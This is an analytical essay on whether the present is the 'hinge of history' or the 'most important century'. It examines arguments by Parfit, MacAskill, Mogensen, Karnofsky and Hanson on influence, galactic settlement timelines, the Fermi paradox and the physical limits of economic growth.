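# The "most important century" argument under slow growth, and how claims of an unusually influential time are tested

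## What it means to call a period the most important

The hinge of history is a time when people have far more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, and the hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is such a time. According to the *Hinge of history* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the hypothesis's open supporters include Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, who writes of the "most important century". Supporters often link the claim to the speed of modern economic and technological change. That speed may not last, and much of the dispute is over how much of the claim would still hold if change slowed.

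### Parfit's claim

Parfit made the claim several times over three decades but never argued for it at length. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he began his discussion of future generations by calling the subject the most important part of moral theory, "since the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". Without defending the remark, he went straight on to a puzzle about personal identity, which was whether a given person would have existed if their parents had conceived a child a month later.

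At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between the first two. He saw a much bigger difference between the second and third, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, with 5,000 years behind and a billion ahead). He expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about total happiness but value science, the arts and moral progress, since the highest achievements in all of these would lie in the future.

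Parfit's argument is about how much depends on survival. It holds in any century when people can destroy themselves, so it gives no reason to rank the next few centuries above later ones. To rank them higher, Parfit also needed the premise that the danger is greater now than it will be later.

Parfit came nearer to stating the claim in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." The discoveries of the last two centuries, he said, had made the world change faster than ever before, and people would soon have greater powers over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive ...", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit combined the pace of change, the growth of human power and the danger of extinction without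 saying how much of the claim rested on each.

Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could start a civilization that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and the present may be the most critical part of the history of the universe. William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, complains in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit "simply asserts" the claim in his written work, but he also records the one argument Parfit gave in the talk. Parfit argued that human history could end soon in various ways, the simplest being a very large asteroid (he thought nuclear war was probably not one of them). People can guard against many of these dangers by settling other parts of space, and once they have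 done so, they will be living in a less critical time.

The asteroid example covers too long a period. Asteroids threatened people in the Stone Age too, though nobody could do anything about them then, and they will remain a threat for as long as everyone lives on one planet. MacAskill thinks that growth may well slow and that humanity may stay mainly Earthbound for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Parfit's argument would then apply to that whole time, not just to the next few centuries.

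Parfit's last published statement, in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), is more cautious. He wrote that what now matters most is how people respond to risks to humanity's survival, and in the same pages he condemned rich people's failure to prevent the suffering and early deaths of the poorest. His claim about survival concerns priorities, and someone can accept it without believing that the present is the most important time.

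All these statements rest on a view now called longtermism, which holds that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in judging actions. Parfit contributed to it partly by attacking the social discount rate, which some economists use to count an effect for less by a fixed percentage for every year that it lies ahead. At a rate of 5% a year, Parfit pointed out, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thought this indefensible. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, the distance is no excuse, and he saw no reason to treat distance in time differently. Rejecting the discount rate does not by itself commit anyone to longtermism, which also requires that people be able to affect the far future in ways they can foresee. But with a steep discount rate the hinge of history would hardly matter, because even if a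 century settled the next million years, only its effects on the first few hundred would carry much weight.

### Change, pivotal events and influence

"Important" is a loose word, and people who call a period important can mean quite different things by it.

People who call a period the most important may mean that technology, wealth and ways of living change greatly during it. Parfit's remark that the world has never changed so fast is a claim of this kind. But great change can have little effect on the distant future if later events undo it, or if it would have happened anyway a century later.

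Calling a period the most important can also mean that it is pivotal, so that what happens in it determines what follows. The test is how much the future would differ depending on how events in the period turn out. A pivotal period does not have to be eventful, and the people living through it may not notice anything unusual.

MacAskill uses a third property, influentialness, which is how much expected good a person can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly. Expected good counts each possible result in proportion to its probability. To distinguish influential from pivotal, he imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future of the human race but could not have known it. MacAskill says this person lived at an unusually pivotal time but not a particularly influential one, because without that knowledge they could not turn resources into large amounts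 of expected good.

Under MacAskill's definition, people's influence depends on the opportunities they have, whether or not they use them. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have discouraged him from entering politics, was highly influential even if they chose not to and changed nothing. Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that a rich philanthropist has. A high risk of extinction would not make people influential if nobody could reduce it. The risk would interest historians, but knowing about it would not help anyone decide what to do. The definition counts only direct spending because earlier people could otherwise match the influence of later ones by investing their money and passing it on.

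MacAskill restates the hinge of history as the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential (in the top million, for instance) of the astronomical number who will ever live. He admits that this is bolder than what Parfit wrote. Parfit wrote about the next few centuries, while MacAskill asks about present lifetimes because he wants an answer that bears on what people should do now. He also suggests that Parfit would have accepted only the conditional claim that people today are among the most influential ever if civilization survives the next few centuries.

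In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen thinks that MacAskill's restatement may have changed the meaning of Parfit's claim. As Mogensen reads Parfit, the hinge is a time when the survival of the species is especially uncertain. MacAskill's version includes a vast future population as part of the claim. Anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity was not going to die out soon, and so would have no urgent reason to work against extinction, which is the reverse of what Parfit wanted to say. Mogensen instead requires only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which allows a real chance that there will be hardly any. This change looks right, and it affects the calculation of how improbable the claim is.

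Mogensen finds a second difficulty. Expected good depends on whose probabilities are used, and MacAskill says his definition uses those of people making the assessment today. But people today, told about the hunter-gatherer's situation, can see that the right act would have had enormous expected value. By that standard, the hunter-gatherer was able to do a great deal of good but did not know it, which makes the distinction between pivotal and influential less clear.

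Mogensen credits a referee and Ben Eggleston with a revised definition of influence. Under this definition, a hunter-gatherer's influence depends on what they would have done if they had tried to do as much good as possible, given their own factual and moral beliefs. We then use today's beliefs to judge how good that act would have been in expectation. An ignorant person at a pivotal moment scores low, because their ignorance would have led them to the wrong choice. This seems to be the definition MacAskill needs, and it fits the ordinary thought that influence requires both an opportunity and the ability to recognize it. Mogensen still doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between spending and investing, particularly when the spending goes toward changing other people's values.

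### Karnofsky's two meanings

Karnofsky uses the phrase "most important century" for two claims, one larger than the other, which he distinguishes in a post on his blog, Cold Takes, titled *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*.

The smaller claim is that this is the most important century for humanity, because during it humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events. Civilization could end, or it could change so much that such humans no longer exist or make up only a very small part of the population. Karnofsky has two possible causes in mind. One is digital people, meaning minds like ours running on computers, who could copy themselves and work far faster than anyone could follow. The other is AI systems that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives. Either way, this century would be the best opportunity that humans as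 we know them will ever have to shape what comes after them. Other centuries could still be the most important for other species. For chimpanzees, it was perhaps a century in which humans were emerging.

The larger claim concerns all intelligent life in the galaxy. Whatever becomes the main force in world events might create very stable civilizations with fixed values, and these might fill the galaxy for billions of years. If enough of those values become fixed this century, no later century will matter as much.

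Karnofsky gives the smaller claim a probability of at least 50% and the larger one at least 25%, and he warns that both figures are rough. Both apply only if something like PASTA is developed this century. PASTA is his acronym for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can advance science and technology in place of people. Someone who saw a 50% chance of such AI by 2100 would halve the figures, to at least 25% and at least 12.5%, before counting any other way the century might turn out to be the most important.

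One objection is that earlier centuries also shaped the long-run future, since the present grew out of them. Karnofsky replies in a footnote that their effects on the coming transition were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to it. In MacAskill's terms, even if earlier people lived at pivotal times, they were not influential. Karnofsky is also less attached to the phrase "most important" than his critics sometimes assume. He chose it largely as a wake-up call, and he would still think his general idea importantly right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. An argument that some other century will matter more could therefore refute the label without refuting his practical conclusion.

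### Growth, and what depends on it

Writers who think the present is decisive usually give one of two reasons. The first is that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", the stage at which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. On this view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall within a few centuries as people grow wiser or settle other planets, so getting humanity through the danger secures everything that comes later.

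The other reason is lock-in, when values or institutions become so stable that they last for an extremely long time. MacAskill associates one version of this argument with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of AI. In this version, an AI system more intelligent than any human would make lock-in possible, and its goals, or those of the people who controlled it, would then determine the rest of history.

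Economic growth enters both stories as a measure of how fast the world is moving. Economists state it as the percentage by which total output, adjusted for inflation, rises in a year. Growth compounds, which means that each year's increase is a percentage of a total that already includes the earlier increases. At 2% a year, an economy of size 100 reaches 102 after one year and 104.04 after two, and after *t* years it is 1.02 to the power *t* times its original size. The doubling time is the number of years at which that multiple reaches two:

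ln 2 ÷ ln 1.02 ≈ 35 years

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same doubling time without logarithms. After 70 years the economy is four times as large, and after 350 years, or ten doublings, it is about a thousand times as large. If it had instead gained the same 2 units every year, it would be eight times as large after 350 years.

Parfit's 2011 statement drew on the speed of change, and Karnofsky's probabilities depend on an invention that he thinks could speed up change further. But neither the billion habitable years ahead nor the fact that everyone still lives on one planet depends on this century's growth rate. The question is which parts of the case need fast growth, and which would hold even if growth fell far below today's rate and stayed there for thousands of years.

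## Why a delay of 100,000 years would still leave the present unusual

Karnofsky's argument about when people might settle the galaxy is the part of his case that depends least on economic growth. He makes it in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), the post that opens his series on the most important century. He expects readers to find it absurd that they happen to live at a turning point in the galaxy's history, and he says the same thought kept him sceptical for years. He answers that the alternatives are strange too, because someone who puts the turning point 100,000 years away, or is sure it will never come, still has to believe something remarkable about the present.

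### Three views about settling the galaxy

Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance of a productivity explosion by 2100, set off by advanced AI. Soon afterwards, people or their digital descendants could send spacecraft to other stars. Machines there would mine materials, build robots and computers, and run long-lasting settlements on solar power. He finds it hard to be confident whether this would be good or bad, especially if human settlement stopped other life from ever emerging.

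People with what Karnofsky calls the "conservative" view agree that humanity will eventually develop the technology he describes, but think he is far too optimistic about AI. He first supposes that they expect this to take 500 years, about the time since the Scientific Revolution began. He then considers a case much more pessimistic than slow growth without collapses, in which science and the economy stagnate, today's civilizations crumble, many others rise and fall, and the technology arrives only after 100,000 years. That is ten times as long as civilization has existed so far.

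People with the "skeptical" view think that neither humans nor anything descended from them will ever spread through the galaxy.

Karnofsky draws the history of the galaxy as a line, with marks for events such as the first life and the first computers. On that line, his own view and the conservative view look identical. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the longer delay is a tiny fraction of its history:

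100,000 ÷ 13,800,000,000 ≈ 0.000007, or one part in 138,000

If the chart were 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover 6.9 million years, and a delay of 100,000 years would fill about a seventieth of a pixel. A delay of 500 years would take up one part in 28 million of the chart's width.

The delay is also short compared with what might follow. Karnofsky allows 1.4 billion years for filling the galaxy, a figure he gets by dividing the distance to its outer edge by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. He thinks this is probably a massive overestimate. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most published estimates are nearer 10 million years. The delay is one part in 14,000 of the longer estimate and 1% of the shorter one. If the resulting civilization then lasted 10 billion years, the delay would be one part in 100,000 of its lifetime.

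So the conservative view still puts people alive today among the first of an enormous number who will ever exist. It also means that, of the hundreds of billions of star systems in the galaxy, ours is the one whose inhabitants go on to fill the rest. Karnofsky draws his chart on a linear axis, on which every year takes up the same space, but the fractions don't depend on the choice of axis, and he thinks a logarithmic version would look just as weird.

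### What the delay costs the argument

Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular", but he understates this concession. A period of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, and nothing in the timeline distinguishes the present one from the rest. Each pixel on the imagined chart covers 69,000 centuries, too many to show any single century. The argument supports the claim that people live in an unusual era, which could last up to 1,000 centuries, and it would support the same claim in the year 50,000.

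He comes close to saying so in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Karnofsky says that if a galactic civilization is 10,000 or 100,000 years away, a timeline still makes it look as if "we're in the most important pixel", then corrects this to the pixel "where that all happened". Wiblin suggests that even if change is slow, this may be "the wildest millennium, even if it's not the wildest century", and Karnofsky agrees. But 100,000 years also contain 100 millennia, so he needs a further argument to single out this millennium, such as the argument that today's growth cannot continue for long.

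In the same interview, Karnofsky divides his series into three claims. The first is that humanity could eventually build a stable civilization across the galaxy. The second is that it could do so much sooner than people expect, because automating the work of scientists and engineers might turn 100,000 years of progress into ten years or even one. The third is that AI looks likely to make that possible this century. His conclusion about this century depends on all three, since the first alone supports only the claim that we live in an unusual era.

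The delay may even weaken the case that the present is unusually important. Karnofsky says that if AI speeds everything up, its arrival will be "the crucial time" for settling what the future civilization values and who runs it. By the same reasoning, if the technology arrives in 100,000 years, the crucial time will be then, and people alive now would be living through a very long preparation for it.

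### How confident a sceptic can be

Karnofsky lists many reasons sceptics could give for doubting that humans will fill the galaxy with lasting settlements. Settling other planets may be impossible in practice, nobody may want to do it, or those opposed may stop the rest. Settlements may not last for billions of years. Humanity may destroy itself first. Another species may fill the galaxy before humans do, or may already have spread through it and be hiding. The world may even be a simulation.

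He thinks these possibilities, in which people never settle the galaxy, are together more than 50% likely. But he rejects the claim that settlement is close to impossible.

A made-up example shows why these positions are so far apart. Suppose there are six independent obstacles, any one of which would prevent settlement, and each has a 15% chance of being real. The chance that none is real is 0.85 to the power 6, or about 38%, which leaves a 62% chance that settlement never happens. To be 99% sure of that, a sceptic would have to give each obstacle a probability of about 54%, or be nearly certain of a single one. Karnofsky thinks nobody knows enough about the limits of technology, or about what people will choose over many thousands of years, to be that sure.

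He also argues against some of the obstacles individually. If misaligned AI (AI with goals incompatible with human survival) destroyed humanity, it might itself spread through the galaxy, so what people did about AI would still matter for billions of years. Hidden aliens would have to be leaving the energy of all the visible stars unused, though they could use it for almost anything, including defence against species like ours. No rival species seems to have filled the galaxy in the past 13.8 billion years, and by his slow estimate humans would fill it in only about 1.5 billion more. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the early universe had no planets on which life could begin, and the chance of a rival may not have been constant over time.

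Karnofsky thinks the present is odd even on a confident sceptic's view. If people stay on Earth forever, he says in the interview, human history will still have had only one short burst of scientific progress and economic growth, and people today are living in it. This makes the present unusual for how much changes, but it doesn't give people today unusual influence over what comes later, which is all that will matter to many sceptics.

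### The empty galaxy

If people can settle the galaxy, it is puzzling that nobody else has done it. With so many stars, even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, yet astronomers see no sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" One possible explanation is that something always stops civilizations before they spread. If so, it will probably stop humanity too, and the sceptics are right.

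Sandberg and colleagues argue that no such explanation is needed. They examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, which treats the guesses as certain. Sandberg and colleagues use a simple example to show how misleading this can be.

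Suppose nine conditions must all hold before a star produces a civilization, and the chance of each is somewhere between 0 and 20%. If each chance is 10%, the middle value, a star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if each chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%, the galaxy has no civilizations in 21% of simulations. This is because a few low values among the nine are enough to make civilizations extremely rare, a possibility that is left out when only the middle values are used.

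Sandberg and colleagues then use ranges that reflect what scientists know. The widest by far, spanning 200 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), is for how often life begins on a suitable planet. The median number of civilizations per galaxy is 0.32, but a small share of very optimistic cases raises the average to 27 million. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, the model gives a 52% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that they are alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence raises both figures, by an amount that depends on which observation is used.

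| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy found whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| No civilization has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The failure to observe other civilizations is therefore mostly evidence that life rarely begins. It lowers the model's median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but the estimate of how long civilizations last by a factor of two at most. The unlikely step is probably in humanity's past, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival. The result would change if scientists were much less uncertain about the early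 steps, or radically uncertain about how many civilizations ever become detectable.

Karnofsky relies on this paper when he says that humanity has probably already taken the hardest steps toward filling the galaxy. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Sandberg and colleagues show that the empty sky can be explained without a future barrier, not that no such barrier exists. By their own account, the empty sky is very weak evidence about whether interstellar travel is possible. The 99.6% figure comes from a model in which civilizations do spread between the stars. Someone who doubts that they can has no reason to be surprised that no settlers have arrived, and should use the lower figures in the table. So the paper removes one argument for the skeptical view without giving much support to Karnofsky's.

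Karnofsky says he would become much more sceptical if astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because whatever had kept those beings from spreading would probably stop humans as well. A century of slow growth or disappointing AI would not have this effect on the argument from the timeline, which already allows for a delay of 100,000 years.

### From early to influential

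Being early does not by itself give anyone influence. The first people to live beside a river affect who lives there 10,000 years later only if something they do lasts that long.

Karnofsky addresses this doubt in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, a reply to readers who had told him to call them in a few thousand years. He looks so far ahead for longtermist reasons. He is not convinced by the objection that nobody can affect everyone who will live over the coming billions of years, so it is better to help the people within reach. He gives reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe as an example of something that could matter for that long. He adds that even if he could think of no examples, he would still want to look for some, which is a good reason to do research but not evidence that the research will find anything.

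The length of the delay hardly shows on the chart, but it greatly affects how likely anything done today is to last long enough to shape settlement. Suppose someone changes an institution today, and the change has a 99% chance of surviving each century. The chance that it lasts until settlement begins is 99% if that happens in 100 years, 95% if it happens in 500 years, and about 0.004% (0.99 to the power 1,000) if it happens in 100,000 years. The first chance is more than 20,000 times the last. The survival rate is invented, but any steady rate of loss has the same effect over enough centuries.

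Extinction is the clearest exception, since it is permanent. But it would be just as permanent in any of the other 999 centuries, so, as with Parfit's argument about survival, this is a reason to single out the present only if the danger is greater now.

Karnofsky suggests that even a tiny effect on the world 100,000 years from now could be hugely amplified, because so many people might live afterwards. In expected value this can be true. A 0.004% chance of helping an astronomical number of people may outweigh the certainty of helping a few, provided that the person acting can tell whether the distant effect would be good or bad. But Karnofsky himself distrusts this kind of reasoning. In the 2021 interview he contrasts two arguments for working on AI. The first is that an enormous event may well be coming soon, which deserves attention even if people value the far future quite conservatively.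 The second is that the future is so vast that even a very small chance of affecting it is enough. He says he has never been comfortable making big, unconventional bets on the second argument, but a delay of 100,000 years would leave him relying mainly on it.

### Complaints about "wild" claims

Karnofsky calls his own claims "wild" and "wacky", and some critics think he relies too much on this to persuade readers, since people who are warned that a claim will sound crazy are less likely to reject it for that reason. Critics also complain that he never gives a clear test for what makes one century more important than another, so his meaning can shift to suit each argument. The 100,000-year delay is one of their best examples. They ask how he can defend a claim about this century while also saying that, in the scheme of things, it hardly matters in which of the next 1,000 centuries the technology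 arrives.

Defenders reply that Karnofsky was writing blog posts rather than academic papers, and that critics have mistaken his description of how he tries to think, critically and with as much rigour as possible, for a boast about the posts. His account in the interview partly supports this defence. He says he wrote the series as a readable guide to longer technical reports, which Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped run, had produced so that sceptics would have something definite to criticize. He also accepts that a claim to be living in the most important of all centuries carries a high burden of proof.

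The critics are right that none of this justifies moving from a claim about an era to a claim about a century. Karnofsky is right that his view shouldn't be dismissed merely because it makes the present look special, since the conservative view does too. But if every view makes the present look special, that isn't evidence for any of them. The claim that this century is decisive is also far more specific than the claim that one of the next 1,000 centuries will be, so it needs more evidence.

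### How Karnofsky has put the case since 2025

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, and he now makes the case mainly in terms of AI. In another interview with Wiblin in July 2025, he said that people may be about to create "the second advanced species ever". Humans are the only known species that can transform the world and make their own technology, and advanced AI would be another. He rated humanity's handling of this at close to 0 out of 10, and talked about helping "maybe humanity's most important event ever" go better. He has a large financial stake in AI because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

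He still discusses the older theme. In August 2025 he appeared on *The most important century*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast whose topics included whether the last century's economic growth can continue and whether scientists have already made the easiest discoveries. But the argument about a second advanced species, unlike the one about the galaxy, depends on when such AI arrives. If it were 500 years away, the people with the best chance to shape it would be those alive then.

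## Why today's growth must end, and what a slowdown implies

No single century stands out on a timeline of billions of years, but economic growth might narrow the period further, because it compounds so quickly that today's rate cannot last long. If it can last only a few thousand years, people today live in a short and unusual part of history, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in two blog posts in September 2009, and Karnofsky took it up in 2021.

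### Running out of atoms

Hanson (2009), in *Limits To Growth*, started with a world economy that doubles about every 15 years. In 10,000 years it would double 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10<sup>200</sup>. The galaxy contains about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. With ten billion people at the start, each atom would by then have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people living as people do today. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century, at about 0.7% a year, would still grow by a factor of 10<sup>3010</sup> in a million years.

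A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, which is faster than the world economy usually grows. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, used 2%, his estimate for countries that are already rich. Poorer countries can grow faster by adopting methods that others have developed, but only until they catch up. After 8,200 years at 2%, the economy would have grown by a factor of

1.02<sup>8,200</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>

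Karnofsky estimated the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so this overcounts if anything. The result is about 5 × 10<sup>69</sup> atoms, each of which would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, because light can't cross the galaxy in 8,200 years.

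The growth rate affects when the economy reaches this size, but any steady rate gets there.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to grow by a factor of 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 32,600 |
| 1% | 70 years | 16,300 |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,200 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 4,700 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 3,500 |
| 100% | 1 year | 234 |

MacAskill accepts the argument and gives his own version, in which 10,000 years of 2% growth would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. This implies about 10<sup>67</sup> atoms. Karnofsky's count is several hundred times higher, but the difference hardly matters, because an economy growing 2% a year grows several hundredfold in just over 300 years. Even if the true number of atoms were a million times Karnofsky's count, growth would reach the limit only about 700 years later.

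Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated a much nearer limit in 2011 from energy use. He assumed that it grows by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold every century. After about 1,400 years, people would need as much energy as the sun gives off. The galaxy has about 100 billion (10^11) stars, so using all of their output would take only 11 more centuries. Karnofsky adds these figures to get 2,500 years. He does not know whether the average star gives off as much energy as the sun, but if it gave off a tenth as much, the limit would come only a century sooner.

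The energy limit is less decisive than it looks, because an economy can grow without using more energy. MacAskill mentions that the American economy grew by about half over 20 years while its energy use stayed flat. But if energy use stopped rising today and the economy kept growing at 2% a year, each unit of energy would have to produce about 400 million times as much value in 1,000 years as it does now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* finds similar limits for computation, which makes it harder to escape the problem by moving the economy onto computers.

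### Whether value needs matter

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value, not matter. In a 2009 reply on the economics site Econlib, he predicted that people would have working virtual reality within a century and that everyone could then rule their own simulated utopia. He saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not continue forever inside these simulations. They would not need much computing power, he argued, because nobody would care whether they were accurate down to the microscopic level.

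Hanson replied by asking how good life in a simulation could possibly be. He imagined someone with barely enough to live on choosing between two offers. The first is today's average income, about 20 times higher. The second is a standard of living 10<sup>140</sup> times higher, but only if 69 ten-sided dice all show a one. Hanson assumed that the value of income rises with its square root, so 100 times the income is worth ten times as much. On that assumption, the person should roll the dice, because the size of the prize outweighs the tiny chance of winning. Hanson did not believe any experience could be worth such a gamble to a human being.

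In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan imagined a universe with one person and a very good virtual reality machine, which made whatever the person thought of happen. If the person found this as good as reality, he asked Hanson, why not say that their standard of living was infinitely higher than ours? Hanson answered that for that to be true, the person would have to be willing to give up half of their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. In remarks reported in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he also said that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but that creatures like us would gain only limited value from the extra detail.

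Karnofsky's readers raised the same objection, and he answered it in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He agrees that value does not have to be packed into each atom separately. If people valued some new experience at 10<sup>85</sup> dollars, one person having it would make the economy as large as his calculation requires, even though a person contains only about 10<sup>28</sup> atoms. But the experience would be worth 10<sup>71</sup> times what the world now produces in a year. Someone who cared only about expected value would accept almost certain death for a one in 10<sup>71</sup> chance of having it.

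Karnofsky then tries to make the economy as valuable as he can imagine. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, which he thinks is far too generous, and that every second of a "perfect year" is equally good. He uses 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds for a year instead of about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup>, an error that works against his argument by making the limit slightly later. At 2% growth, the economy would take about 9,000 years to become as large as if every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year. For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better still.

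Karnofsky does not claim that this is impossible. He thinks reaching such an economy would require people to discover what they fundamentally value and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. Anyone who understood that would probably rearrange things and come close to the limit in a burst, so he sees no reason to expect steady growth of 2% a year along the way. This seems to me the stronger half of his reply in one respect, because it does not depend on knowing where the limit is.

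In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *This Can't Go On*, one reader objected that the appeal to atoms was poor physics, because a radio broadcast of an opera uses up no atoms, and proposed information as the true limit. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. Commenters put it at about 4 × 10<sup>106</sup> bits for the whole galaxy. Even an economy that began with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach that limit in about 12,400 years, so changing the limit from atoms to information adds only about 4,000 years.

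A limit on information is not a limit on value. In a 2009 comment on Hanson's post, Toby Ord pointed out that a finite number of possible arrangements implies some maximum value, but nobody knows how large it is, and some arrangements might even have infinite value. Karnofsky agreed in the comments that the calculation about atoms is best understood as an aid to intuition, not as an airtight argument. This does little to weaken his case, which only requires that 10,000 more years of 2% growth be unlikely. A trend about two centuries old is weak evidence that it will continue for another 10,000 years.

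### One of about 80 centuries

Karnofsky infers that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. Each century of 2% annual growth multiplies the economy by about 7.2, so 82 of them multiply it by about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>. If the economy can never become that large, there can be no more than about 82 such centuries, whether they come one after another or with long slow periods in between.

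The exception is an economy that repeatedly collapses and recovers, since each collapse makes room for more growth. But for the economy to grow at 2% a year for 1,000 centuries, disasters would have to destroy nine-tenths of it about 790 times.

Eighty centuries is a long time compared with recorded history, but the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries. Eighty centuries would be one part in 125,000 of that time. However, the inference is based only on how fast the economy grows in each century, not on how much influence people have over what comes later.

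Hanson tried to connect the two a few days after his post on atoms. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he imagined how our distant descendants would remember the present. They would have spread through space and split into many local cultures. Growth would be slow because they would already have discovered almost everything worth knowing. Most of them would have little more than they needed to survive, because groups that chose to have many children would grow faster than the economy. In these ways, they would be more like our hunter-gatherer ancestors than like people today.

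Hanson took the name "dreamtime" from Aboriginal stories about an age that set the laws and values for everything after it. He thinks people today can act on false beliefs because they are rich enough to survive their mistakes, and because knowledge grows so fast that anything seems possible. They also share one connected world, so a single choice about nuclear weapons, global warming or "rampaging robots" can affect everyone. Their descendants may remember that a few such choices permanently changed the options open to later people.

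A slow future matters to this argument because a dream time is special in that it ends, and what people do in it lasts because the slow-growing societies that follow are too scattered to coordinate on anything else. But Hanson says only that a few choices *may* have had this effect. His forecast of poverty also assumes, as he acknowledges, that nobody will stop fast-growing groups from having as many children as they like. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he wrote that he had let himself be distracted by delusions and had thought too little about how culture would change within the dream time. He has kept the broader view, and in September 2026 he described the modern era as "a brief but consequential few centuries".

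### What an early slowdown does to the odds

MacAskill doubts that people today are the most influential ever, but he calls fast economic and technological progress the strongest argument that they live at an unusually influential time. Suppose humanity's fate depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, such as advanced AI or especially dangerous weapons. When technology advances quickly, people work through the possible inventions faster, so any given century is more likely to include a critical one.

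MacAskill adds that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least 10% to the idea that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present. How much of this belongs to the present century depends on how long the fast growth lasts. The following figures are only an illustration, and they spread the 10% evenly over the period:

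- If fast growth lasts 82 centuries, each one gets 10% ÷ 82, or about 0.12%.
- If it lasts four centuries, from 1800 to 2200, each one gets 10% ÷ 4, or 2.5%.

An early slowdown makes the present century about 20 times as likely to be the most influential. The fewer centuries of fast growth there are, the rarer each one is, so people who expect growth to fade soon cannot use that expectation alone to dismiss the claim that the present is unusual.

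But the calculation keeps the 10% fixed while the fast period shrinks to a twentieth of its length. If the 10% shrank in proportion, it would fall to about 0.5%, and each of the four centuries would get 0.12%, as before. Whether it should shrink depends on why growth slows. If growth slows because people have already made most of the important discoveries, then the critical ones probably came during the short fast period, and the 10% doesn't need to change. If growth slows because there are fewer researchers or because research has become harder, critical technologies may still lie ahead, and people in the slow centuries would have to handle them.

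Suppose instead that every doubling of the economy is equally likely to bring the critical invention. A century of 2% growth contains nearly three doublings. In a simmer scenario, where growth of about 0.2 to 0.5% a year continues for some 25,000 years, a century contains between 0.3 and 0.7 doublings. The present century would then be at least four times as likely as any single slow century to contain the invention. But the 250 slow centuries together would contain at least 70 doublings, so the invention would be far more likely to come in one of them than in the present century.

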